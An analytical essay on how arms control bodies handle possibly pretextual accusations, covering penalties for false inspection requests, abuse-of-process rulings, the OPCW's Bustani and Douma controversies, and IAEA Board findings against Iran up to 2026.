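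Carelessness is easier to prove than a hidden motive. The Council could ask the minister who relied on an anonymous post what anyone in Norland had done to check it, and an empty file would show that no one had. But a government could also refuse to open its file by saying the contents are secret.

### How a penalty can silence honest accusers

The following numbers are invented, to show what happens when a council penalises accusers without being able to read their motives.

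This example assumes that honest accusers are wrong 40% of the time and that pretextual accusers are always wrong, although real pretexts can be true. A perceptive council labels a quarter of honest errors and half of pretexts as abuse. A confused council can't tell them apart and penalises half of all unfounded requests.

| | Perceptive council | Confused council |
|---|---|---|
| Honest accuser's risk of a penalty | 40% × 25% = 10% | 40% × 50% = 20% |
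| Pretextual accuser's risk of a penalty | 100% × 50% = 50% | 100% × 50% = 50% |

A state that accuses in bad faith faces the same risk before either council, but the council's confusion doubles the risk for a state that accuses honestly.

Honest accusers could also make up most of those penalised. If 90 out of 100 requests are honest and 10 are pretexts, both councils penalise five liars, but the perceptive council also penalises nine honest accusers and the confused council penalises 18.

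A heavier penalty doesn't fix this. Suppose an inspection is worth 15 points to the honest government and 60 to the liar that wants to see the submarines, and a penalty takes 100 points from either. In front of the confused council, the honest government stays silent because its expected penalty is 20 points, more than the inspection is worth to it. The liar's expected penalty is 50, less than the inspection is worth to it, so it goes ahead. Stopping the liar would take a penalty above 120, but the honest government already stays silent at anything above 75. With the perceptive council, any penalty between 120 and 150 stops the liar and leaves the honest government willing to ask.

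The perceptive council can set a penalty that deters the liar but not the honest accuser, as long as the liar stands to gain less than five times as much. The limit for the confused council is two and a half times. The real gap could easily be wider. A government may value a rival's naval secrets or an excuse for war very highly, and it keeps that benefit for itself, whereas an honest accuser shares the benefit of exposing a violation with every other treaty member.

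This example leaves out the best argument for a penalty, which is that a government that could be penalized for a mistake will check its evidence more carefully, so honest accusers should be wrong less often. But Norland can check only so much from outside a closed plant, and the purpose of an inspection is to find out the rest.

### Why Strasbourg can punish abuse

Courts have much more experience with this problem than arms control bodies do. The European Court of Human Rights must reject an individual's application if it abuses the right to apply. Its *Practical guide on admissibility criteria* defines abuse as using a right harmfully, for purposes it was not meant to serve. That definition largely fits an abusive inspection request too.

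The Court calls rejection on this ground an exceptional measure, but it does use it. The Court's guide, updated in February 2026, cites more than twenty cases and sorts them into five types: misleading the Court, insulting it, leaking confidential settlement talks, filing vexatious applications, and misbehaving in national proceedings connected with the case. The guide gives no total, so it doesn't show what share of applications end this way.

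The judges require "sufficient certainty" that an applicant meant to mislead them. They can often find it in the case file, because the worst cases involve false identities or forged documents. One applicant used his website and YouTube to urge people to send the Court automatically generated complaints, and it received almost 18,000 of them. He openly said that he aimed to cause a backlog and paralyse the Court's work.

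A more recent case shows that such a rule can defeat a complaint that may otherwise have merit. A man seeking asylum in Belgium had a final judgment from a Brussels tribunal, and complained that he still hadn't received the accommodation or material help the law required. To get an urgent order from the European Court of Human Rights, he said he was living on the streets. The Court rejected his application after finding that this was false and that he had deliberately tried to mislead it, according to its *Inadmissibility decision concerning Belgium* (2026). Luna Lanckvrind, writing on the blog Strasbourg Observers in October 2026, sees the ruling as extending the abuse rule beyond its previous scope.

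The man may still have had a good case against Belgium. A court can accept dismissing a good case because the loss falls mainly on the person who lied. But if an arms control council dismissed a true accusation because the accuser had lied about something else, Sarrow's other neighbours would still be living next to the nerve agent.

The Strasbourg judges can also bar lawyers who systematically bring abusive cases, much as the CTBT's Council could suspend an accuser. They can reopen a final judgment if the applicant concealed an important fact, provided the government could not reasonably have known it and asks within six months of learning it. The arms control clauses provide no similar way to reopen a decision, although evidence of a government's motive tends to come out late.

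### What judges do when the accuser is a state

The Strasbourg abuse rule covers only individual applications. It does not apply when one government brings a case against another.

Article 294 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a court or tribunal dismiss a government's claim at the outset if it is an abuse of legal process or looks unfounded on its face. The article covers only certain disputes, mostly about how coastal states use their rights over nearby waters. Either the defendant or the judges can raise it. At the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, the main proceedings then pause, and the parties have at most 60 days to submit comments. No tribunal is known to have dismissed a case under Article 294.

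The International Court of Justice has been just as reluctant. As of 2018 it had rejected every claim of abuse of process, according to the International Law Blog (2018). In an early case, Senegal argued that Guinea-Bissau was misusing the Court to cast doubt on an arbitration award, but the judges found that Guinea-Bissau had properly used its right to come to the Court. Governments kept trying the argument, and *Taking Stock* (Tattersall and Khan, 2020) reported that the Court had yet to uphold it. The Chinese law professor Gao Jianjun describes abuse of process as a leftover defence for states that have no other valid objection, and says it is hard to win.

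The Court again rejected an abuse of process argument when Iran sued the United States over sanctions. The United States had argued that a win would give Iran an "illegitimate advantage" for its nuclear programme. According to an opinion attached to the judgment of the International Court of Justice (2021), the majority cited a test of "clear evidence" without applying it. The opinion also raised the question of whether the Court could ever find an abuse of process once it had decided that it had jurisdiction.

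Judges apply rules against abusive applications to individuals, who have little power to retaliate, but like diplomats, they hold back when the applicant is a government. This is partly because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction in some form. A reputation for punishing applicants could make governments less willing to consent.

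Judges still have some advantages over a council of states. They have to give reasons, and they don't depend on Norland for votes or gas. Council members also know that they may want to accuse another state one day, and a broad definition of abuse could then be used against them. Judges have also sometimes been willing to examine a government's motives. Lo Giacco notes that the Strasbourg court has developed case law on bad faith since 2004. Those cases concern governments that restricted people's rights for a hidden purpose. The government is the defendant, so the judges are protecting someone from the state, and they can study how its police and courts behaved. An arms control council examining an accuser's motives would rarely have a similar record to study.

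### Can the accused sue?

Days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine asked the International Court of Justice to rule that Russia had abused the Genocide Convention by falsely alleging genocide in eastern Ukraine as an excuse for war. Russia replied that Ukraine's own case was an abuse of process. The International Court of Justice (2024) rejected that objection because it saw no exceptional circumstances.

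But the Court also declined to rule on the false accusation. The judges said that even if Russia had accused Ukraine in bad faith and used the charge as a pretext, this "would not in itself constitute a violation" of the convention (quoted in Arab News, *The UN's top court says it has jurisdiction*). Lo Giacco calls the ruling a missed opportunity.

Ukraine might have done better under a treaty like the CWC, which expressly requires its members to refrain from unfounded inspection requests. A false request would break that rule, but the rule doesn't cover false accusations made in speeches. The United States has publicly accused Sudan without requesting an inspection, so the CWC's cost clause could not apply to the United States even if the accusation were malicious.

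The Court did agree to decide whether Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas region (Verfassungsblog, 2024), as Ukraine itself had asked. A ruling in Ukraine's favour would clear its name without requiring anyone to prove what Russia's leaders were thinking. But when the Court accepted the question, almost two years into the war, a final decision was probably still years away.

### Is a bad reputation punishment enough?

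For accusations made outside a treaty's procedures, loss of reputation is usually the only penalty. There is some evidence that governments care about it. Ukraine put its own conduct before a court to repudiate Russia's justification for the war, as the World Politics Review points out, and 32 other states intervened. Asada describes an American fear of an inspection that finds nothing, which is partly a fear of losing credibility. The United States' claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 are the best-known case of an accuser damaging its own credibility.

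The evidence that accusers face few consequences is at least as strong. Russia kept making accusations about foreign laboratories for more than a decade despite repeated rebuttals. It invaded Ukraine without first asking the International Court of Justice to rule on its genocide charge, and Ukraine then took the question to the court. In 2003, the United States and Iran accused each other of breaking the CWC, and neither had to prove its accusation to the Council.

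Calling an accuser dishonest is also becoming routine. Lo Giacco describes a surge of claims about pretexts and bad faith in international courts. Ukraine accused Russia of using religious extremism as a pretext for persecuting Crimean Tatars, and Russia said Ukraine's allegations in the same case were made in bad faith. Israel called South Africa's genocide allegations "malicious". Some of these complaints may well be justified, but if nearly every accused government makes them, other governments learn little from each new one.

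Reputational penalties also fall more heavily on the wrong states. A government that other states already distrust has little credibility left to lose, and its allies may repeat the charge whatever the inspectors find. A government known for careful accusations loses far more from a single honest mistake, so it has the stronger reason to keep quiet.

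## How independent are the technical secretariats that check the facts?

A false accusation damages the accuser's reputation only if other governments can find out that it was false, and they can't rely on Norland or Sarrow to tell them. A technical secretariat can replace Norland's account of the pesticide plant with one from its own staff, who work under rules that governments agreed on before the dispute began. This helps only if other states trust the staff, and a government that dislikes a report has an obvious reason to say that the staff were under pressure.

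### The rules that protect the evidence

Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids the Director-General, the inspectors and all other OPCW staff to seek or receive instructions from any government. Member states promise not to try to influence them. Inspectors may still share the outlook of their home country, so the treaty also restricts who can serve on an inspection team. The Director-General picks the team for a challenge inspection, and the Verification Annex excludes citizens of both the accuser and the accused. Norland can send an observer, but none of the inspectors can be its citizens.

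Physical samples need protection against tampering by either side. Inspectors keep a chain of custody by sealing each sample and recording everyone who handles it. Sarrow may keep a portion of each sample or take a duplicate. If someone added nerve agent to the inspectors' vial after it left the plant, Sarrow could point to its own clean sample.

Samples that leave the country must go to at least two OPCW-approved laboratories, which the Director-General selects. When the OPCW investigated who was responsible for a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, it had results from two such laboratories and added a third, along with a forensic institute and an independent chemist, according to the OPCW (2023).

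The Secretariat also checks the laboratories by sending them control samples whose contents it knows. After someone poisoned the former Russian double agent Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read from a confidential laboratory report that mentioned traces of BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people. He suggested that BZ, rather than the nerve agent Novichok, had poisoned Skripal. The OPCW explained a few days later that the BZ came from a control sample, as Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right* (2026) recounts. Lavrov could use the control sample to support a false story partly because hardly anyone else could read the report.

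Secretariats also try to keep facts separate from judgements. Inspectors report what they found, and member states decide whether it breaks the treaty, so staff don't have to declare a government guilty. The IAEA's reports on Iran divide the work this way. But some facts leave member states very little to decide. If inspectors reported a tank of nerve agent in Sarrow's shed, the violation would be obvious.

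### When can the staff start an investigation?

If OPCW inspectors notice something doubtful during a routine visit to a declared site, the staff raise it with the state concerned. If the state's answers don't resolve the doubt, Article VIII requires the staff to tell the Executive Council.

Technical secretariats cannot inspect an undeclared site on suspicion alone, according to *OPCW Member States Must Counter Russian Obstruction* (2021), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Inspectors on a routine visit to Sarrow's plant could ask about an odd delivery, but they couldn't search a warehouse across the road that Sarrow had never declared.

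The main exception is Syria, where the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission does not need a new accusation from a member state for every incident, because the OPCW (2020) bases the mission's work on Council decisions of February and November 2015. According to the interim report on Douma (copy hosted by Bellingcat, 2020), the mission's task there was to gather facts about an attack "as reported in the media". But Syria had also asked for a visit, and the choice of sites was subject to consultation with its government.

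A second team, the Investigation and Identification Team, can name those responsible. The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), a decision by the full conference of member states, gives it standing authority over attacks in Syria that the Fact-Finding Mission has found occurred or likely occurred, and over cases on which an earlier UN investigation did not issue a report. The team chose which of these cases to investigate based on the severity of the attack, the amount of reliable information and the chemical involved. Outside Syria, the decision lets the Director-General help identify perpetrators only if a state investigating an attack on its own territory asks.

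The staff can inspect declared sites without a request from any state, and can raise any doubts that come up there. In Syria they can also investigate reported attacks and name the attackers. They have no standing authority to do this in Sudan.

One advantage of this limit is that it stops a country from using the staff to make an anonymous accusation. If the staff could investigate any suspicion, Norland could pass them a tip about the pesticide plant and never appear as the accuser. Sarrow would get the inspectors, and nobody could ask whether Norland had abused a right, because Norland would not have used one. But an honest small country that is afraid of Sarrow might be willing to report what it knows only anonymously, and under the present rules it will probably keep quiet.

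### The removal of José Bustani

On 21 March 2002 the United States asked the Executive Council to call for the resignation of José Bustani, the Brazilian diplomat who had run the OPCW since 1997. Member states had renewed his term by acclamation less than two years earlier. Seventeen Council members voted for the motion, five voted against and 18 abstained, according to the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*. The motion failed because it needed 28 votes, two thirds of all 41 members.

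The United States then called for a special session of the full conference, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The conference also requires a two-thirds majority, but it doesn't count abstentions. The 48 votes were 87% of the yes and no votes, but less than half of the states that took part. The Council's 17 votes to 5 would also have been enough under this rule, so the United States could win in the conference without a higher level of support.

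The United States accused Bustani of poor financial management, a lack of transparency, negligence and destroying staff morale. The conference's decision referred only to a "lack of confidence" in him. Bustani told the Tribunal, which hears staff disputes at international organisations, that the conference had given in to political pressure and that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. Outside the case, he has said that the United States wanted him removed because he was trying to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have put OPCW inspectors there and weakened the argument for war.

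The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision outside the Tribunal's jurisdiction. In July 2003 the judges ruled against the OPCW. They accepted that grave misconduct might justify removing a Director-General, but only after a fair hearing before an independent and impartial body, and Bustani had not had one. If states could end his appointment whenever they liked, the judges said, officials would be vulnerable "to pressures and to political change". They awarded him the pay he would have earned until May 2005, less any sums he had received on leaving, plus €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs.

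The judges found the dismissal unlawful, but they did not rule on his claim that the conference had misused its authority under American pressure. They also did not establish why the United States wanted him dismissed.

The ruling gives the next Director-General only weak protection. It came almost 15 months after the vote, when a successor had long been in office, and Bustani did not ask for his job back. The OPCW paid the compensation, not the government that had demanded his removal. A powerful state that wants to remove a Director-General could consider the compensation a very small cost, particularly when other members share it.

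### Who may name the attacker?

For most of the Syrian war, the OPCW's own investigators could report that someone had used chlorine or the nerve agent sarin, but not who. From 2016, a joint body of the UN and the OPCW named attackers, blaming the Syrian government for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. Russia vetoed the renewal of that body's mandate in the Security Council in 2017. The OPCW's Director-General at the time, Ahmet Üzümcü, called the lack of anyone to assign responsibility a "major gap", according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*.

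Britain proposed that the OPCW fill the gap itself, and the conference agreed in June 2018 by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. Members had first rejected five amendments, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Reuters' *Russia Envoy* (2018) reported that Russia, Iran and Syria were among the opponents. The 82 votes were 77% of the yes and no votes, but 62% when abstentions are included. The decision would have failed under the Council's rule, as would Bustani's dismissal.

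Opponents argue that the treaty never gave the staff this job. When the investigators asked Russia for information about Douma in 2022, it replied that the conference had exceeded its powers and that Russia therefore had no duty to cooperate. At the 2021 conference, Laos also said the team was outside the treaty's mandate, according to *OPCW*, Quinn's summary of the meeting. Russia led an attempt there to remove the team's work from the annual report.

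The 2018 decision relies partly on the conference's broad power to decide any matter related to the treaty. It also cites a passage in the Verification Annex that requires inspectors investigating alleged use to report anything they learn that might identify a weapon's origin. Those are reasonable grounds, but a permanent team that picks its own cases has a broader role than inspectors who report a clue they come across during an investigation. The critics have an arguable legal point, although a large majority of the states that voted yes or no rejected it.

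Some also object on political grounds that assigning blame turns technical staff into participants in the quarrel. A chemist can identify chlorine from a sample, but to say who dropped it, investigators have to decide which witnesses to believe and whose helicopters were in the air. The accused government will say they chose the answer they wanted. Pakistan complained in 2021 that taking decisions without consensus produced only "politicization and hollow grandstanding".

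But barring the staff from saying who was responsible leaves the most damaging part of the accusation to the accuser. Suppose a nerve agent kills people in a Norland border village, and OPCW inspectors confirm the chemical but may not discuss who used it. Norland can cite their report and announce that Sarrow did it. Even if the inspectors found good evidence that a Norland unit was responsible, they would have to leave it out. A state facing a pretextual accusation would be better off if investigators could say who the evidence implicates.

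According to the OPCW, the team cannot assign individual criminal responsibility or make a final finding that a state has broken the treaty. In practice, if the team finds that a state used chemical weapons, the member states have little left to decide, because the treaty bans all use of these weapons. The 2018 decision treated Syria's use of chemical weapons as establishing "by direct implication" that Syria had failed to declare and destroy its whole stock.

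### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018, during a Syrian army offensive, dozens of people died in an apartment building in Douma, near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed Syria a week later. Syria and Russia said rebels had staged the scene. In March 2019 the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, probably chlorine.

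Two OPCW inspectors disputed how the organisation had reached this result. Ian Henderson, who had helped the mission from its Damascus office, studied two gas cylinders found at the scene. He concluded that they had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from the air, which would suggest a staged attack. His assessment appeared on a website in May 2019.

Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had written most of the mission's first draft, complained about missing evidence. In June 2018 he and his colleagues had consulted German military toxicologists, who said that the victims' rapid collapse and foaming at the mouth did not fit chlorine. The final report mentioned neither the consultation nor the toxicologists' opinion. Whelan (2026) says it also failed to report that certain chlorinated chemicals at the scene were at levels one would expect in nature. He writes that his letter to the Director-General,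 Fernando Arias, disputed only how the organisation had investigated, not whether an attack had happened. More than two people may have shared the concern. According to a meeting summary circulated at the United Nations (2020), a dissenting inspector said that by July 2018 the team had "serious misgivings that a chemical attack had occurred".

Arias said the mission had left out Henderson's assessment because it "pointed at possible attribution", SABC News reported, and the mission had no authority to assign blame. This reason is unconvincing because the mission had commissioned its own experts, who estimated how far the cylinders had fallen. Evidence that a cylinder fell from a great height points to an aircraft as clearly as evidence that it was placed by hand points to rebels.

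The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) gives better reasons to be cautious about both men's claims. External investigators, who interviewed 29 people, found that Henderson had continued his study after the mission's leader told him not to contact outsiders, and had given university professors a USB drive containing highly protected material. He hadn't seen all the witness interviews, laboratory results or expert assessments. Whelan had agreed in writing to the interim report of July 2018 and left the OPCW the next month, before the mission did most of its analysis. The investigators found that both men had broken confidentiality rules, but they had too little evidence to say that either had put the assessment online.

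However, the inquiry was about leaks, so it did not examine whether the toxicologists were right or why the final report had ignored them. Whelan challenged his penalty, originally seeking €350,000, and in late 2025 the ILO tribunal awarded him €20,000 because the OPCW had not followed due process. Al-Bab, a critic of Whelan, stresses that the case did not concern what happened in Douma.

It did bring out some awkward documents. Maté (2026), a journalist who has long supported the two inspectors, quotes a filing in which the OPCW acknowledges that the toxicology information "was not included in the Final Report". When Whelan asked two former colleagues to help him reach Arias, they forwarded his email to Arias's chief of cabinet. By Whelan's account, they were told that Arias's instructions were "to not engage with this person".

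The Investigation and Identification Team published its own report on Douma in January 2023. It had examined more than 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples. It concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders and that chlorine from one had killed 43 people, whom the team identified by name.

The team also tested explanations that Syria and Russia had put forward, including that somebody had dropped a cylinder from a neighbouring building to fake an air attack. Experiments and computer models showed that the cylinder had to hit the roof at 50 metres per second or more to break through, and the 16-metre drop from that building was too short to reach that speed. An expert simulated almost 80,000 trajectories, and the results suggested that both cylinders could have fallen from about 175 metres, even though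 one landed nose-down and the other nearly flat.

A toxicologist new to the case found the symptoms broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. Maté objects that this expert considered only witnesses' accounts and did not address the foaming visible in videos of the dead. That is a fair question, but it concerns one gap in a large body of evidence. The investigators also found nothing concrete to support the claim that rebels had staged the attack. The 2023 report is a much better guide to what happened than either inspector's objections.

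The OPCW still handled the disagreement badly. It could have printed the German toxicologists' opinion in 2019 and explained why the mission had set it aside. Judges at the International Court of Justice routinely attach their disagreements to a judgment, so readers can see what the majority had to answer. The OPCW had good reason to protect witnesses, some of whom had received threats, but it could have withheld their names and still published a scientific argument about foaming. Instead, it left the argument out and then pursued the people who complained, which made it easier to believe the cover-up story that Russia was already promoting.

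Whelan goes further and says that powerful outside interests had co-opted a few senior officials. The material he cites shows an omitted opinion and unanswered letters, but it does not show a government giving orders. He does point out that the chief of cabinet, who would have vetted his request to see Arias, had been France's representative to the OPCW when France joined the air strikes. The ban on national instructions does not stop the organisation from hiring a diplomat straight from a government with a stake in the result.

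### Money, appointments and access

A hostile minority cannot easily cut off the OPCW's money. The conference passed the budget for 2022 and 2023 by 102 votes to 12, with 18 abstentions. Russia and its allies have sometimes delayed budget decisions in the Council, but FDD found that they had not stopped the organisation's work.

Slow pressure on the budget works better. For about a decade governments mostly froze the budget in euros, and Arias told them in 2021 that inflation had eroded the organisation's programmes. At 2% inflation a year, a frozen budget loses about 18% of its purchasing power in ten years without anyone having to vote for a cut. The treaty's staffing rules don't protect against this, or against a large contributor threatening to stop paying, as Bustani says the United States did.

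Much also depends on the Director-General, who selects the inspectors and laboratories and decides how to treat a dissenter. A Director-General serves four years and may serve one more term if member states agree, so anyone who wants a second term has a reason not to annoy them. Bustani had already been unanimously reappointed when the conference removed him, so even that level of support did not protect him. Ordinary inspectors are safer because member states don't vote on their jobs, but they still work for a Director-General who is subject to this pressure.

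The safeguards for samples are much stronger. A government that wants to falsify a result would have to get past the seals, the duplicate sample and at least two laboratories. Keeping inspectors away from the evidence is far easier. Syria refused to let the attribution team visit Douma. In 2018 it told the OPCW that the two cylinders were in a "secure location", and in 2021 it reported that they had been destroyed. The team had to work from the measurements, photographs and samples that the first mission had collected.

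Refusing access can also hurt an innocent state, because the staff cannot clear a site they haven't seen. Sarrow might refuse inspectors entry only to hide the submarines, and Norland's charge about nerve agent would then stay unanswered for years.

In Syria the obstacle disappeared only when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and the new authorities began to cooperate. The old government had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. The OPCW has since learned of more than 100 others that may have been involved, and its staff visited more than 20 of them between March 2025 and the spring of 2026. At least four may be places that Syria should have declared. The new authorities have also handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents.

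## Does a collective finding by a board prevent pretexts?

Even if the inspectors' facts support its accusation, Norland needs a group of governments to agree that Sarrow has broken a treaty. The IAEA's Board of Governors has the longest record of deciding such questions. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015) reports that the Agency had by then dealt with more non-compliance cases than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined. On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Israel began bombing Iran the next day.

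### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the state to correct it and reports the case to the Agency's members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. Norland can give the inspectors a tip about hidden uranium in Sarrow, but the case goes no further by this route unless they report non-compliance.

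Officials use their judgement at each step, although the Statute's wording makes the process sound automatic. The staff usually try first to settle a problem quietly with the state. This avoids embarrassing an innocent state, or the Agency if its inspectors have made a mistake. Most cases fall under agreements that states concluded because of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Those agreements require the Board to give the accused state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. Since 2003 the staff have also no longer considered themselves bound to use the word "non-compliance" in their reports. Findlay approves of this change because it leaves the verdict to governments and protects the staff's reputation for neutrality.

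The Board has few punishments of its own. It can cut off technical help, ask for nuclear material back or suspend a state's membership rights. Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions or authorise force, so the Board's main decision is usually whether to refer the case there.

Governments have never agreed on what non-compliance means. The Agency's glossary, which has no legal force, defines it as a violation of a safeguards agreement. This leaves open what counts as a violation, which could include both a clerk's error in a uranium ledger and a secret enrichment plant.

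A finding also does not establish that a state has a weapons programme. Alvira's *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (2026) points out that safeguards exist to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons or "for purposes unknown". The Agency can therefore act when it has lost track of some uranium, without showing what anyone meant to do with it. It has limited authority to look for weapons work that involves no nuclear material. According to the US Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), Mohamed ElBaradei, then the Agency's Director General, said in 2005 that it had no mandate to look for "every computer study on weaponization".

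### The states the Board found against

By 2015 the Agency's staff had reported eight states to the Board, which had found six of them in non-compliance. The mildest case was Romania's. In 1992 its new government asked the Agency to inspect one of the country's institutes, because the fallen regime of Nicolae Ceaușescu had not declared that it reprocessed 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. The Director General, Hans Blix, reported this to the Board on 16 June. The next day the chair said the Board was satisfied that Romania had put things right, and asked Blix to tell the Security Council "for information purposes". The Board used the same wording for Libya about a decade later.

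ElBaradei later wrote that the Romanian government wanted "to further discredit the former Communist president". If he was right, the Board's second-ever finding began as a true accusation made with an ulterior motive. It did little damage because the regime it discredited was already gone.

The other findings concerned governments that were still in power.

| State | First report to the Board | Finding | Time between | Support on the Board |
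|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991 | July 1991 | Days | 31 for, 1 against, 3 abstaining |
| North Korea | June 1992 | April 1993 | 9½ months | Fewer in favour than for Iraq |
| Iran | September 2002 | September 2005 | 3 years | Fewer than for North Korea |
| Syria | November 2008 | 2011 | Over 2 years | Fewer than for Iran in 2005 |
| Iran (later investigation) | November 2019 | June 2025 | 5½ years | 19 for, 3 against, 11 abstaining |

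Findlay treats the fall in support from Iraq to Syria as stark evidence that the Board was becoming more politicised. He may be right, but Iraq was also an unusually easy case. It had just lost a war, and the Security Council had given inspectors far greater powers there than they have anywhere else. Governments could therefore agree about Iraq even if they were just as political then as they were later.

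The IAEA Board's delays in finding non-compliance show its caution. In February 1993 it unanimously told North Korea to let inspectors into two more sites, but it avoided calling the country non-compliant until April. By then the inspectors had evidence that North Korea's account of its plutonium was wrong and had spent months asking it for explanations.

The first finding against Iran is harder to reconcile with the view that the Board is a neutral filter. In September 2005 the Board based its decision on breaches that ElBaradei had described in November 2003, although he had since reported that Iran had taken steps to correct them. The Board had refrained from making a finding in 2003 after Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend uranium enrichment. In August 2005 Iran resumed uranium conversion, an early step towards enrichment, and the finding followed a month later. The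 breaches were real, but the timing suggests that governments used them to pressure Iran over enrichment. The same resolution urged Iran to take several steps that it had no legal duty to take.

### The states it spared

The staff reported South Korea and Egypt in 2004. The Board was satisfied with a single written report on each and made no finding against either. In September 1981, the Director General told the Board that inspectors could no longer verify that fuel at one reactor in India and one in Pakistan was not being diverted to weapons. He stressed that he was not reporting a breach, and both countries soon accepted extra safeguards.

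Iran also benefited from this leniency. In 2009 the Board called Iran's failure to declare the Fordow enrichment plant "inconsistent with" its obligations but did not find Iran non-compliant. In December 2015 the Board closed its inquiry into possible weapons work, although the Director General had just assessed that Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. Closing the inquiry helped a new nuclear agreement between Iran and six powers take effect.

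Iran accuses the Agency of "double standards", chiefly over its response to the Israeli attacks, but the Board's earlier record gives the charge some support. Romania reported itself and fixed the problem, yet it received a finding of non-compliance when South Korea and Egypt received none. Cooperation can't explain that difference, although it can explain why North Korea received a finding and South Korea did not. Because non-compliance has no definition, the Board cannot answer the charge by showing that it applied the same rule to everyone.

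This kind of discretion protects a state with allies on the Board more than it protects an innocent state. It also somewhat weakens the Board's power to expose a pretext, because when the Board declines to find against a state, other governments can't easily tell whether the reason was weak evidence or the state's allies.

### What the Board found in June 2025

The dispute that led to the 2025 finding began when inspectors detected uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. The Board passed resolutions asking Iran for explanations in 2020, twice in 2022 and twice in 2024, but none formally found Iran in non-compliance. In November 2024 the Board asked Director General Rafael Grossi for a full assessment by the following spring, and he delivered it on 31 May 2025.

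Grossi concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The Agency judged that the three sites had been part of a structured secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had then kept leftover material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018, when someone moved it to an unknown place. Some uranium from metal-making experiments in 1995–2000 was also missing from the accounts. The inspectors couldn't tell whether Iran had used it up, had mixed it with declared stock or was still hiding it.

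Nineteen of the Board's 35 members then voted for the resolution of 12 June, as Asia Business Daily's *IAEA Adopts Resolution on Iran's Failure to Fulfill Nuclear Inspection Obligations* reported. Three voted against and 11 abstained. The text, published as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), makes three findings:

- Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance.
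- The Agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons.
- Because Grossi could not give an assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful, the case raised questions within the competence of the Security Council.

The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb or had decided to build one. According to the Congressional Research Service, US officials have consistently said since 2007 that Iran had not made that decision. The Board put off deciding when to send the case to the Security Council, told Iran what information and access it still had to provide, and backed the talks then under way between Iran and the United States. In their statement *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), the four sponsors (Britain, France, Germany and the United States) called the vote an opportunity that Iran should seize.

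Iran responded the same day by announcing a new enrichment plant in a secure location and faster centrifuges at Fordow. It told the Agency that the new plant was at Isfahan and that inspectors could examine its design information there. The inspectors planned to go on 13 June but cancelled the visit when Israel attacked that morning. A year later Grossi reported that the Agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was, or whether it held any nuclear material.

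### From the strikes to late 2026

The United States joined the attacks on 21 June. By the end of the month the Agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran adopted a law suspending cooperation. The attacks affected seven facilities containing nuclear material. Since then, the Agency has been unable to verify 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Grossi has said this would be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran chose to make them.

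Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions on Iran without waiting for the Board. The Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement contained a "snapback" clause, under which old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. The clause works much like the CWC's blocking rule, except that a single veto can defeat the vote to keep sanctions suspended. The three governments triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Iran had agreed in September on procedures for renewed inspections, but it cancelled that agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another critical resolution, and blamed both the resolution and the snapback.

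The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the Agency stopped nearly all its remaining checks in the country. In June the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution that cited the 2025 finding and demanded access. That resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), deferred a report to the Security Council. The Board requested one on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. China, Russia and Niger voted against, and one member did not vote because it was behind on its dues, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

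Iran's foreign ministry replied that Iran had committed no breach and that the American and Israeli attacks had caused what the Board called non-compliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks can't explain the 2025 finding, because the Board made it before they began and based it on failures going back to 2019. But they do explain many of the later problems. Before June 2025, the Board's main complaint concerned traces of old work. A year later, it was also complaining that Iran would not let inspectors into buildings that one of the resolution's backers had bombed.

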